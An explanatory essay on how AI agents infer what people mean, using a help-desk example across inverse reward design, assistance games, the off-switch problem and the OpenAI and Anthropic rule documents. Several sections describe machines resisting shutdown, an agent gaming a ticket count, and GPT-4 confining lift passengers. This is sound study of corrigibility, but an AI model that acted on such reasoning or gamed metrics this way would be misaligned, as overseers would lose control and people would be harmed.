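The reward she wrote is w̃, a list of weights on features such as time taken and grass crossed, and w\* is the list that would capture what she really wants. M̃ is the world she had in mind. A path through it is ξ, the features of that path are φ(ξ), and π describes which paths a robot would take there if it followed w̃. The expression in square brackets is therefore the true value, on average, of the behaviour that her written reward would produce in the world she imagined. The number β is higher for a better designer. Bayes's rule then turns the formula round:

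P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) · P(w\*)

There was no lava in M̃, so a designer who hates lava and one who doesn't mind it would have written the same reward. The robot therefore remains uncertain about lava but fairly confident about grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined this inference with risk-averse planning, and their simulated robot went round the lava, even in versions where it had no way of labelling lava and had to work from raw sensor readings. The exact calculation usually takes too much computation, because it requires working out how a robot would behave under every reward Alice might have written. One of the researchers' shortcuts treats her written reward as if it were β demonstrations of good behaviour.

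When the manager set her target, she was thinking of a team that could get below 200 open tickets only by answering customers, not of an agent that could close hundreds at once. For that team, wanting a low count and wanting solved problems lead to the same behaviour, so the agent can't tell from her target what she thinks of closing 800 tickets unread.

The method has two weaknesses. The agent has to know which situations the manager had in mind, and nobody records those. The agent's caution also comes more from the planning rule than from the inference. A robot that thought lava as likely to be good as bad, and maximised expected reward, would still cross it if that were the shortest route, so somebody has to decide that the machine should avoid what it is unsure about.

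### Assistance games

Alice writes her reward once and leaves, whereas in an assistance game the person and the machine keep acting together and can respond to each other. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) developed the idea to correct two faults in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, assuming the behaviour is close to optimal. First, a robot that copied the reward it inferred from someone's morning routine would try to get coffee for itself. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently, as if nobody were watching, teaches the robot poorly, because she never shows it where the spare beans are.

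The game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule T that gives the probability of each next state. The reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) depends on the state, both players' actions and the true goal θ, which belongs to a set Θ of possible goals. P₀ is a probability distribution over starting states and goals, and γ is a discount factor for later rewards. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. On each turn, both players act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward. Since the robot's reward depends on a goal it can't see, the robot gains by learning the goal and the human gains by teaching it, without anyone programming either behaviour.

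Their example about office supplies shows how a person can gain by teaching the robot. A person can make two items, and a robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose each paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and each staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that began with no idea of her preference would take this as a sign that she likes paperclips much more and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.04 less, but a robot that infers she values the two about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50. The manager could do something similar by answering one difficult ticket in full while the agent watches.

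Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play optimally using only the current state and its belief about θ. This makes the game much easier to solve than most problems in which two players have different information, though it remains hard.

Uncertainty about the goal can also make a machine accept being overruled. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot may act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the agent plans the mass closure, which is worth 10 if the manager meant B, −12 if she meant A and −4 if she meant C. With the posteriors above, acting at once is worth 6 − 3.6 − 0.4 = 2 on average. If the agent waits and she always decides correctly, she blocks the closure if she meant A or C, so waiting is worth 6 on average, 4 more than acting at once.

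She may also decide wrongly, with probability ε. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10ε, which is still better than acting at once if she errs less than 40% of the time. If the agent becomes 95% sure of B and gives the other 5% to A, acting at once is worth 8.9, and waiting is worth less than that if she errs more than about 6% of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows more generally that the robot never disables the switch when the human is perfectly rational, but when the human is fallible, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

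For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a much larger one in the video game Minecraft, where an assistant that can't see the blueprint helps a person build a house. The grid is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. A standard learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, apparently because most of its early guesses about where to put a block were wrong and lost it points. The AssistanceZero algorithm uses one part of a neural network to predict the blueprint and another to predict the person's next action. It then uses both predictions to plan, with a search procedure like the one that plays chess and Go.

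In simulation, AssistanceZero built about 26% of each house and reduced the simulated person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built 3%. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When a participant broke one block of a wall that was too high, it removed the other excess blocks.

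The training required a model of how people build, which Laidlaw and colleagues based on 18 recorded sessions with five people. It also required a definite goal for every session. The participants building Minecraft houses had a blueprint on their screens, but most office work has no goal that definite, and the manager has nothing like a blueprint in her head. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models the same way, with one model playing the user, another judging the result, and written task descriptions serving as the hidden goals. Whoever wrote those descriptions would decide what sorts of things users want.

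In later work, a language-model agent infers the goal without further training. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, have a model write out several candidate intentions and score how well each fits the conversation, and their system uses the scores to choose between acting and asking a question. On a benchmark of household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of the simulated users' preferences, against 44% for a system trained specially for the purpose. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) solves assistance games exactly, but only those in which the robot's uncertainty can disappear in a single step. At the help desk, one step won't be enough if the manager's next action suits A and B equally well.

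### The same behaviour fits opposite goals

All these methods assume something about how people turn goals into words and actions, usually that they do it fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what a machine could learn without such an assumption. In their setup, the machine is given the person's whole policy, π, meaning what she would do in every situation, so there is nothing left to observe.

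They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The pair explains her policy, π, if p(R) = π. They then define an opposite planner, −p, which does with any reward what p would do with the negative of that reward. This means −p(R) = p(−R), so −p(−R) = p(R) = π. A rational person who wants R therefore behaves exactly like a thoroughly anti-rational person who wants the opposite.

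The manager might want her customers helped and act sensibly, or she might want them abandoned and always choose whatever defeats that aim. Asking her doesn't help, because answering a question is also behaviour, and an anti-rational manager would give the same answer as a sensible one. Nobody would take the second explanation seriously, but Armstrong and Mindermann ask what entitles a machine to reject it.

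Scientists usually prefer the simpler explanation. Kolmogorov complexity measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Going from (p, R) to (−p, −R) adds only a couple of minus signs, so the two are almost equally simple. Some useless explanations are probably simpler than the true one. In one, she wants nothing and just happens to act as she does. In another, her only goal in each situation is to do whatever she in fact does, which makes her perfectly rational by definition. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and these two contain hardly anything else. An explanation that people would accept must also describe her biases, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

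The proof about opposite goals holds for any programming language that can express such simple operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is more complicated than the useless ones, and they support this with informal arguments. The conjecture is plausible, but their conclusion doesn't really depend on it, because a method that can't distinguish a goal from its opposite is useless for choosing what to do.

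Saul Kripke raised a similar problem about rules in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, she should answer 5 to stay consistent. All her past calculations fit both rules. She can't appeal to a rule she learned, such as counting two heaps together, because the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" too.

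Kripke's sceptic goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann. They show that behaviour doesn't reveal which goal a person has, while the sceptic denies that any fact about the person makes one rule the right one. Preferring the simpler rule doesn't answer him either, because simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses only once we know what fact they disagree about. If the manager has never had more than 300 open tickets, her past uses of "under control" fit many rules that give different answers at 1,000, and there may be no fact yet about which of them she meant.

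### Who supplies the background assumptions

In practice people understand one another, and they rarely take a colleague to be anti-rational. The usual reply to both arguments is that shared habits and assumptions settle what the evidence can't. Kripke's solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, is that we say someone means addition when her answers agree closely enough with those of the people around her. Philosophers still dispute both the solution and the attribution. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise note that people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, and infer that they must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as sensible behaviour.

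Agreeing on signals in advance also helps in mathematical models. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a human and an assistant who play repeatedly and both learn. It measures regret, which is how far their total reward falls short of a benchmark, here about 63% of the best achievable. Over T rounds, regret grows roughly as T^(3/4), but only as the square root of T if the two agree at the start on a code linking the human's actions to ways for the assistant to behave. After 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and smaller factors, that is a regret of 100 instead of 1,000.

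A language model gets most of its assumptions from text in which people describe, praise and complain about each other. This probably solves much of the practical problem. Few models would infer that the manager wants her customers abandoned, because almost nobody writes about managers that way. This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because the text helps only if the model treats people's accounts of each other's motives as roughly accurate, and that is one of the assumptions they have in mind.

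It is harder to establish whose assumptions the model has learned. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other research in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. They conclude that any account of what someone really wants also contains information about whoever produced it. A model's account of what the manager wants will reflect the assumptions of the people who wrote its training text, the workers who rated its answers and the developer who chose both.

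At the help desk, these assumptions enter as the priors. A model trained on many complaints about companies that close tickets unanswered might start with a probability of 0.7 for A. A model trained largely on tasks in which a script checked a number might start nearer 0.3. That difference can determine whether the agent answers customers or closes their tickets, even when the manager's sentence is the same. The manager can't see the priors, and the developer may never have chosen them deliberately. The dependence on the model is clear in the system that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built, where a language model both proposes the possible intentions and scores them. The system can't select an intention that the model never proposes, however well it fits.

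She can correct a bad prior by saying more, provided she knows which misreading to rule out. Developers separately choose whether the agent should try to infer the literal meaning of her words, her wishes or her interests, and they now make that choice partly in writing.

### When the machine stops deferring

The argument from the off switch relied on the machine having sound beliefs about the goal, so it may not hold if the machine's assumptions can be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single mistake can make it fail. In Carey's game, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The machine usually has this formula right, but one time in ten a programming error changes the minus sign to a plus.

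The faulty machine expects at least 2 from the risky action whatever θ is, so it takes that action regardless of the human's advice. The human loses 50 when the machine has the error and θ is 1, which happens 5% of the time. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help. The faulty machine is still uncertain about θ and treats the order to shut down as evidence about it, but under its mistaken formula stopping isn't worthwhile for any value of θ.

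Carey then considers a machine with a separate, hard-coded rule to shut down when told. This makes the human's average result positive again, at 0.9, but the faulty version of the machine takes any path it can find on which nobody can press the button. He argues that designers should prefer safeguards that need only one small, checked component to work over ones that need the whole prior to be correct.

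*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a comic example of such a mistake. A machine built to serve human preferences plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is properly uncertain which colour that is, but quite sure that it should make paperclips.

Another objection applies even if the machine has no bugs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group associated with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes it in *updated deference*. Suppose a machine is unsure which of three goals is right and believes that people know. It has a reason to let them switch it off, since they would then pursue the right goal themselves. But it would often do better to watch them until it has worked out the goal, then pursue that goal with its own greater abilities. Once it has learned all it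 can, it no longer has a reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being switched off now.

Making people's goals harder to infer from their behaviour doesn't solve the problem. If their behaviour reveals the goal, the machine can learn it and stop deferring to them. But if their behaviour reveals nothing, letting them decide has no special benefit, and the machine might as well choose whatever does best on average across the goals that the evidence hasn't ruled out.

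Defenders of assistance games can reply that this is harmless if the machine has learned the right goal. A support agent that knew what the manager wanted would serve her better by ignoring an order she gave by mistake. *updated deference* accepts that a machine guaranteed to learn the right goal would solve the larger problem. But nobody knows how to guarantee that, and people want an off switch for the cases in which the machine has learned the wrong goal and is sure of it.

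*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* suggests looking instead for priors that favour deferring to people from the start. Such a prior might make the machine defer for longer, but what the machine later learned could still outweigh it.

Most language-model agents don't calculate the expected value of being switched off, so neither objection describes them exactly. If they stop when told, either training has inclined them to or the harness forces them to. The practical lesson still applies, because an agent that has read a year of the manager's messages may become confident enough to skip her approval, and it will skip it just as readily when it has misunderstood her. A rule in the harness that holds every bulk closure for approval works however confident the model is, as long as the agent can't avoid it by closing tickets one at a time.

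### Knowing what she means and aiming at it

Even a correct inference is only a belief about what the manager wants. Assistance games build in the motive to act on that belief, because the robot's reward is the human's reward by definition. In *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013), Rob Bensinger argued that nobody should take that motive for granted. A sufficiently intelligent machine would understand what its makers meant, but it would act on the goal they gave it. Understanding that the two differed wouldn't give it a reason to change. Telling such a machine to do what people mean wouldn't be enough either, because its makers would first have to make it care about that instruction in the intended sense.

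In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Paul Christiano calls a system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what she wants, even if it is wrong about what that is. An assistant that buys apples because it believes she likes them, when she prefers oranges, is aligned but mistaken. On this definition, everything from Grice to assistance games makes an agent better at understanding what a person wants, but leaves open whether the agent is trying to do it.

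Bensinger was writing about machines with explicitly programmed goals. Developers of language models work in a different order. They first train the model on text, from which it learns what people tend to mean, and then train it further to act on requests. Such models carry out the ordinary sense of most everyday requests, which is evidence that training can connect understanding to behaviour. The evidence is weaker for cases where a model's behaviour differs from what it understands, such as when the intended result is hard to check and a substitute is easy to count.

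An agent that misread the manager would close the 800 tickets, and so would an agent that understood her but learned in training to make numbers fall. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to machines as well as people, so she can't tell from the closures alone which agent she has. A useful test is to give a fresh copy of the model her sentence and ask whether she would be pleased to find 800 customers' problems closed unsolved. If it answers that she would be furious, the model had the knowledge it needed, though it may not have used it while working, and then a longer explanation from the manager may not change the result.

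## The written rules by which models read instructions

Even when an agent correctly works out what the manager meant, what she would want if she knew more, and what would be good for her, the three may call for different work. Its developer has to decide which one the agent should act on. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the GPT and Claude models, do this partly in long public documents that they also use in training.

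### What a reading can be faithful to

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six targets that designers could give an AI system. A few more invented facts about the help desk show how they differ. The manager meant reading A, that the agent should solve the customers' problems. But she checks the number of open tickets every morning and hasn't read a customer's reply since spring. She doesn't know that 40 of the oldest tickets come from a client who is about to cancel, and she has worked the last six weekends.

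| Target | What the agent does | At the help desk |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What her words literally require | Anything that fits "under control", including closing all 1,000 tickets |
| Expressed intentions | What she meant by them | Works through the customers' problems |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | Lowers the count |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Starts with the client who is about to cancel |
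| Interests | What is objectively good for her | Tells her Friday is unrealistic and urges her to take the weekend off |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it | Answers a bereaved customer first, though the account is worth nothing |

Gabriel reports a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers against very literal obedience. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and got exactly that. Literal obedience has one attraction, which is that anyone can compare the agent's work with the text, but "under control" provides hardly any text to compare it with.

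An agent that follows intentions avoids Midas's problem, but it needs a good grasp of language, institutions and customs. Intentions are also incomplete. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions belong to partial plans, whose details people fill in later. A fast agent will reach many of those details before the manager has decided them. The manager may also intend something foolish or harmful.

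Behaviour provides more evidence, and an agent watching it can respond straight away. But even if the agent could tell which goal the manager was pursuing, it would learn only about situations she has already faced, and so very little about emergencies. People also choose things that harm them, have preferences about how others should live, and learn to want less when they have had little. A manager who years ago gave up hope of having enough staff may act as if she wanted only a lower count. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences aren't enough, since people click on links that neither benefit them nor reflect their values.

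Correcting a manager's preferences to remove the effects of ignorance and bad reasoning would prevent many of these errors, but somebody has to design the correction. The corrected preferences could also still be bad. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that a fully informed person who reasons well about means can still have any goal, so such a manager might want to drive away her most demanding customers.

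People disagree less about the things that make a life go well, such as health, security and friendship. An agent that served the manager's interests wouldn't help her ruin herself, but theft can be in someone's interest. At work, it is also unclear whose interests count, because the company, the staff and the customers all have a stake in the backlog.

Gabriel favours values, in the form of principles that combine the other targets. One is John Stuart Mill's principle that people may act as they wish unless they harm someone else. An agent could follow the manager's direction within such a limit. Somebody still has to choose the principles, and Gabriel thinks the hard problem is finding a fair way to do so among people who disagree. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his definition of values is too vague to use, and proposes defining them as the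 criteria people use when choosing, excluding those that are only means to something else. This definition is more practical, because one can ask a manager how she decided last week whom to answer first.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted such a mixture, in which people direct the model within limits that the developer sets. The newest edition of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, dates from October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes it around five values: being faithful to what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, helping people decide for themselves, and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach.

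The Spec's chain of command determines whose intent prevails. In the edition of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gave every instruction one of five levels of authority, from highest to lowest:

- **Root:** rules in the Spec that nobody can override, most of them prohibitions.
- **System:** rules that OpenAI can vary, for example by product or by the user's age.
- **Developer:** instructions from whoever builds an application on the model. (OpenAI uses "developer" for its customers, not for itself.) At the help desk, this is the company's IT department.
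- **User:** the manager's instructions.
- **Guideline:** defaults that context alone can override. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this hierarchy essentially unchanged in 2026. Text that reaches the model through a tool has no authority by default, so a customer can't get a refund by writing "approve all refunds" in a ticket. OpenAI loosened this rule slightly in October 2025. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), models may sometimes treat tool output as having implicit authority if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. A business's own written refund policy would presumably qualify.

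To find out which instructions apply, the model gathers all the candidates and drops any that conflict with the wording or implied intent of a higher-level instruction, any that a later message at the same level replaces, and any that look like mistakes. The model therefore has to interpret instructions before it can rank them. Suppose the IT department has written "Do not contact customers without approval", and closing a ticket automatically sends the customer a notice. Read literally, the instruction may not cover closing a ticket, but the department probably meant it to. The model's interpretation determines whether it can follow a manager's instruction to close tickets.

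OpenAI used to give the example of a user who asks for help to "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. The 2026 edition of its rules for models discusses the letter and spirit of instructions at greater length. By Mowshowitz's account, a model should follow both, cover several readings at once where it can, and check with the user if she might not endorse her request on reflection. OpenAI warns that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases people didn't anticipate, and that one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. The model may raise what the user might have overlooked, but it mustn't treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

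In Gabriel's terms, OpenAI wants models to follow expressed intentions and discuss informed preferences with the user. An agent that discovers that the client is about to cancel should tell the manager, who can then change her priorities. The written rules don't show how often models ask in practice.

The rules treat evidence from earlier conversations similarly. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a user who wants help comparing job offers and has previously mentioned wanting predictable hours. The model may use that preference if it states the assumption and lets the user correct it. In another example, which Mowshowitz quotes, a user orders chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation shows a severe peanut allergy. The model should ask whether to add a note to the order, rather than ignore the allergy or tell the restaurant about it without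 asking.

When people change their minds, the Spec generally favours the later instruction. If a user has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and then asks for a lava cake, the model should check first, and order it if the user says they want it despite the earlier rule. Under the same approach, a manager who banned unanswered closures on Monday and demanded a count below 200 on Thursday night would have to say that she was lifting the ban. Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than the Spec allows.

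OpenAI introduced two principles for agents in September 2025. Under the first, the model is like a consultant working under a written scope of work, and may act only with the client's explicit or implicit agreement on permitted actions, subgoals and costs. "Implicit" agreement leaves much to interpretation, since the manager and the agent have never discussed bulk closures. Under the second, the model should keep side effects small, prefer reversible steps, and disclose irreversible ones. In October 2026 OpenAI moved this second principle from root level to user level, so users can now explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although according to the AI model he consulted, it made no practical difference. A new root-level rule requires models to treat side effects as real, even when the task looks like a test, unless someone has explicitly told them otherwise.

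The Spec's rules can be unclear too. In March 2026 OpenAI explained that the preamble, which states the company's goals, helps resolve ambiguity in the rest of the document but is not an instruction to the model. Benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, and the company doesn't want its models to pursue it on their own, so an agent should not neglect the backlog because it has thought of something better for the world. But one of the three goals in the preamble was to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate", which the 2025 edition explained as protection from legal and reputational harm. If the preamble guides interpretation, then the company's interests have some influence on what unclear rules mean.

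### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's judgment. Anthropic accepted that specific rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but argued that they can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. It therefore keeps absolute rules, called hard constraints, for a few high-stakes matters, and elsewhere tries to explain its reasons so that the model can apply them to new cases. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as rules of action and the constitution as an account of character and virtue, and thinks the 2026 edition of the Spec widened the difference.

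Anthropic asks Claude to look for several things in a request. Immediate desires are the results the person wants from this exchange, final goals are the purposes behind the request, and background desiderata are unstated standards the answer should meet. The manager's immediate desire is a smaller or better-ordered backlog by Friday. Her final goal is probably that customers get help and stay with the company. The background desiderata might include writing to French customers in French and leaving the ticket categories alone, standards she wouldn't think to mention even if asked about her goals.

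Claude should interpret a person's immediate desire neither too literally nor too liberally. An agent would be reading the instruction too literally if it closed 1,000 tickets because the wording permits it, and too liberally if it concluded that bad products caused the backlog and spent the week redesigning the returns process. Anthropic doesn't give a formula for finding the point between these, and it is hard to see how it could.

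The constitution also covers its own interpretation. Where the text is unclear, Anthropic wants Claude to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, judging by the text, the company's explanations and views on particular cases, and Claude's understanding of its broader intentions. This test is demanding, and two careful readers could disagree about which reading passes. Claude is also interpreting the document that is meant to govern it, which raises the same worry as letting an agency interpret the statute that governs it. However, the constitution makes Anthropic's "legitimate decision-making processes" the final authority, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*. Operators, the businesses that deploy Claude, rank below Anthropic, and users rank below operators.

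### The same tickets under both documents

Suppose 300 of the tickets are more than 60 days old and the customers who filed them have stopped writing. Neither the manager nor the IT department has mentioned such tickets, and closing one sends the customer a notice that nobody can take back.

Under OpenAI's rules, the agent has to consider whether the manager implicitly agreed to closures on this scale, and should keep irreversible effects small. Under Anthropic's, it has to consider whether 300 abrupt notices would serve her final goal and meet the standards she takes for granted. A careful agent following either set of rules would probably close the obvious duplicates and show her a list of the rest.

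If the manager replies "Close all 300, no answers needed", the reasoning differs more. OpenAI now lets a user explicitly override the principle on side effects, so the agent should warn her about anything she has overlooked and then close the tickets, unless a higher-level rule forbids it. Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, but also to weigh harm to others, so Claude would probably object and then comply. If a dozen of the tickets reported overheating batteries, an agent following the Spec would have to decide whether a rule against harm outranked her order, while Claude would have to judge whether the danger outweighed her right to decide.

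The manager therefore decides whatever she states explicitly, unless the IT department or the model's developer has ruled it out. The model decides most of what she leaves unsaid, using standards its developer wrote. The developer could have written different standards, and she would probably never have noticed.

### When models disagree about the rules

Ordinary language leaves gaps in a developer's rules, as it does in a manager's sentence. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift and gave it Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The laws forbid a robot to injure people or let them come to harm, and rank this above obeying human orders. After the model received news of a deadly virus and a lockdown, a couple got in and insisted on going to the lobby. The model locked them in to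 keep them safe, and let them out only after being told that some time had passed.

In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges which of two responses better follows a written principle, and the developer uses those judgments in training. If the judging model takes "harm" to mean only physical injury, the trained model may learn that reading, even though nobody chose it or wrote it down.

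He and colleagues measured how far such judgments diverge. They adapted 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Claude and asked five openly available models whether the responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The share exceeded 85% for two of those rules, including one to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

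The researchers also told each model to read the rules either narrowly, by their text, or broadly, by their purpose, and picked out the conversations where the two readings led to opposite verdicts. Without either instruction, all five models leaned towards the broad reading on average. The tendency varied by rule, and most models leaned towards the narrow reading of a rule against offending non-Western cultural traditions. So if a developer doesn't choose a method of interpretation, the model will still apply one, which may vary by rule.

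Their measure of disagreement is entropy:

D(s) = −Σ P(y) · log₂ P(y)

Here s is a conversation, y is a possible verdict (complies or doesn't), P(y) is the share of interpreters who reach that verdict, and the sum runs over the verdicts. D is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. If one interpreter in twelve dissents, D is about 0.41.

One remedy was to give all five models the same method of interpretation. He and colleagues wrote 12 methods, based on the canons judges use to interpret statutes, and tested them on 5,000 conversations using the five rules the models had disagreed about most. For every rule, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the models had no method. Which methods helped depended on the rule. Many reduced disagreement about a rule to "minimize assumptions about the user not explicitly supported by the dialogue", but only a few did so for the one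 about humanity's benefit. It is a little worrying that the rule about assumptions was among the worst five, because it directly affects how a model reads an instruction.

The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. This time a single model judged compliance using each of the 12 methods, and He and colleagues chose the five rules on which the methods disagreed most. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and they kept those that reduced disagreement. In one version of the procedure, they also rewarded the smaller model for staying close to the original text. The table shows average entropy over the 5,000 conversations, none of which they had used to develop the new wordings.

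| Original rule (shortened) | Before | Revised rule (shortened) | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | 0.345 | Do not infringe them | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | Contain nothing that violates these freedoms | 0.051 |
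| Minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.016 |

These reductions are large, between 72% and 95%. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change of meaning in the versions shown. But three of the revisions turn a duty into a prohibition, which requires less. A cake recipe neither opposes nor promotes torture, so interpreters could disagree about whether it follows a rule to oppose torture, but hardly about whether it follows a rule not to promote it. Similarly, changing "treat customers with respect" to "do not insult customers" would cause fewer arguments, but an agent could then comply while politely closing 800 unsolved tickets.

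He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee the meaning the rule's author intended, but it can make a misreading easier to notice. A manager whose agent always closed silent tickets would find out in the first week and could forbid it, but might not if the agent closed them only on some days. The exact figures probably don't apply to the latest models, which are far more capable than the five in the study. Today's constitution also gives longer explanations instead of a list of one-line rules, which may reduce disagreement or give interpreters more to disagree about.

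A clear rule also has to affect behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from published specifications. The prompts were written to provoke violations, and other models judged the responses. It found gaps of up to 20% between what the specifications required and what the models did. GPT-4.1, for example, broke a rule to be "rationally optimistic" by making unrealistic guarantees. The judges also had to interpret the specifications, so some of the apparent violations may be disagreements about meaning. All the models tested are now old, but the problem remains. OpenAI conceded in October 2026 that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

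### Who should choose the defaults

Even if a developer's models followed its document perfectly, the developer would still be deciding how instructions are usually read for millions of people who never voted on it. Rozenshtein calls the constitution the charter of a privately governed polity, with Anthropic at the top. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is far too early to make the document hard to amend, but notes that Anthropic hasn't settled who controls amendments. Laws, as He and colleagues point out, come with elections, judicial review and public records of what the drafters intended, and developers' principles had nothing comparable. Anthropic has since partly addressed this by publishing its reasons along with its rules, but no outside body can overrule its interpretation.

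The developers' main reply is that people can change most of the defaults. OpenAI says it places as many instructions as possible at the guideline level, where context alone can override them, and keeps root-level rules for what it thinks all users and developers need. It gives businesses wide latitude over their own users, trusting that overly restrictive ones will lose customers. This is a good answer for a business that has read the Spec and tested the model, but a weaker one for the manager, who didn't choose the software and can't override a default she doesn't know about. The model also decides whether the context overrides a guideline.

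OpenAI also publishes the Spec with a log of changes, puts it in the public domain, and asks for comments. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, found that they largely agreed with the Spec, and made some changes where they didn't. That is better than not asking, but OpenAI chose which disagreements to act on.

Letting the public write the rules has difficulties too. In an earlier Anthropic project, about 1,000 American adults submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. He et al. found that some statements contradicted each other and others were unserious or harmful, such as a proposal that the AI "must protect its existence at all costs". Somebody had to filter the statements, and it isn't easy to tell a bad-faith proposal from a sincere minority view.

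The developers' strongest argument is that some default is unavoidable, since the five models had habits of interpretation even when nobody gave them any. But that doesn't mean the developer has to choose the default. Under either document, the company that owns the help desk could write "never close a ticket without an answer" into the agent's configuration, and this would outrank anything the manager typed on Monday. Someone at the company would first have to realise that the model might otherwise close tickets without answering them.

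## Whether to ask, assume or act

The agent reads the manager's sentence and assigns a probability of 0.3 to meaning A (solve the customers' problems), 0.6 to B (lower the count) and 0.1 to C (sort by urgency). It could act on the most likely meaning, do something tolerable under all three, or ask her. Under decision theory, an agent should ask when the expected gain from the answer, known as the value of information, outweighs the disruption of asking. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this rule to work by Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966.

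### What an answer is worth

The gain from asking depends on what the agent would do without an answer, so calculating it requires a payoff for each action under each reading of the instruction. The payoffs below are invented and penalise mass closure more than those in the off-switch example.

| Action | If she means A (0.3) | If she means B (0.6) | If she means C (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
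| Answer tickets one by one | 10 | 6 | 4 | 7.0 |
| Close tickets in bulk | −20 | 10 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Sort tickets by urgency | 3 | 4 | 10 | 4.3 |

Answering tickets, for example, is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.0. B is the most probable reading, but an agent that chose the best action for B would be choosing the one with the lowest expected value of the three, because that action does so much harm if she meant A.

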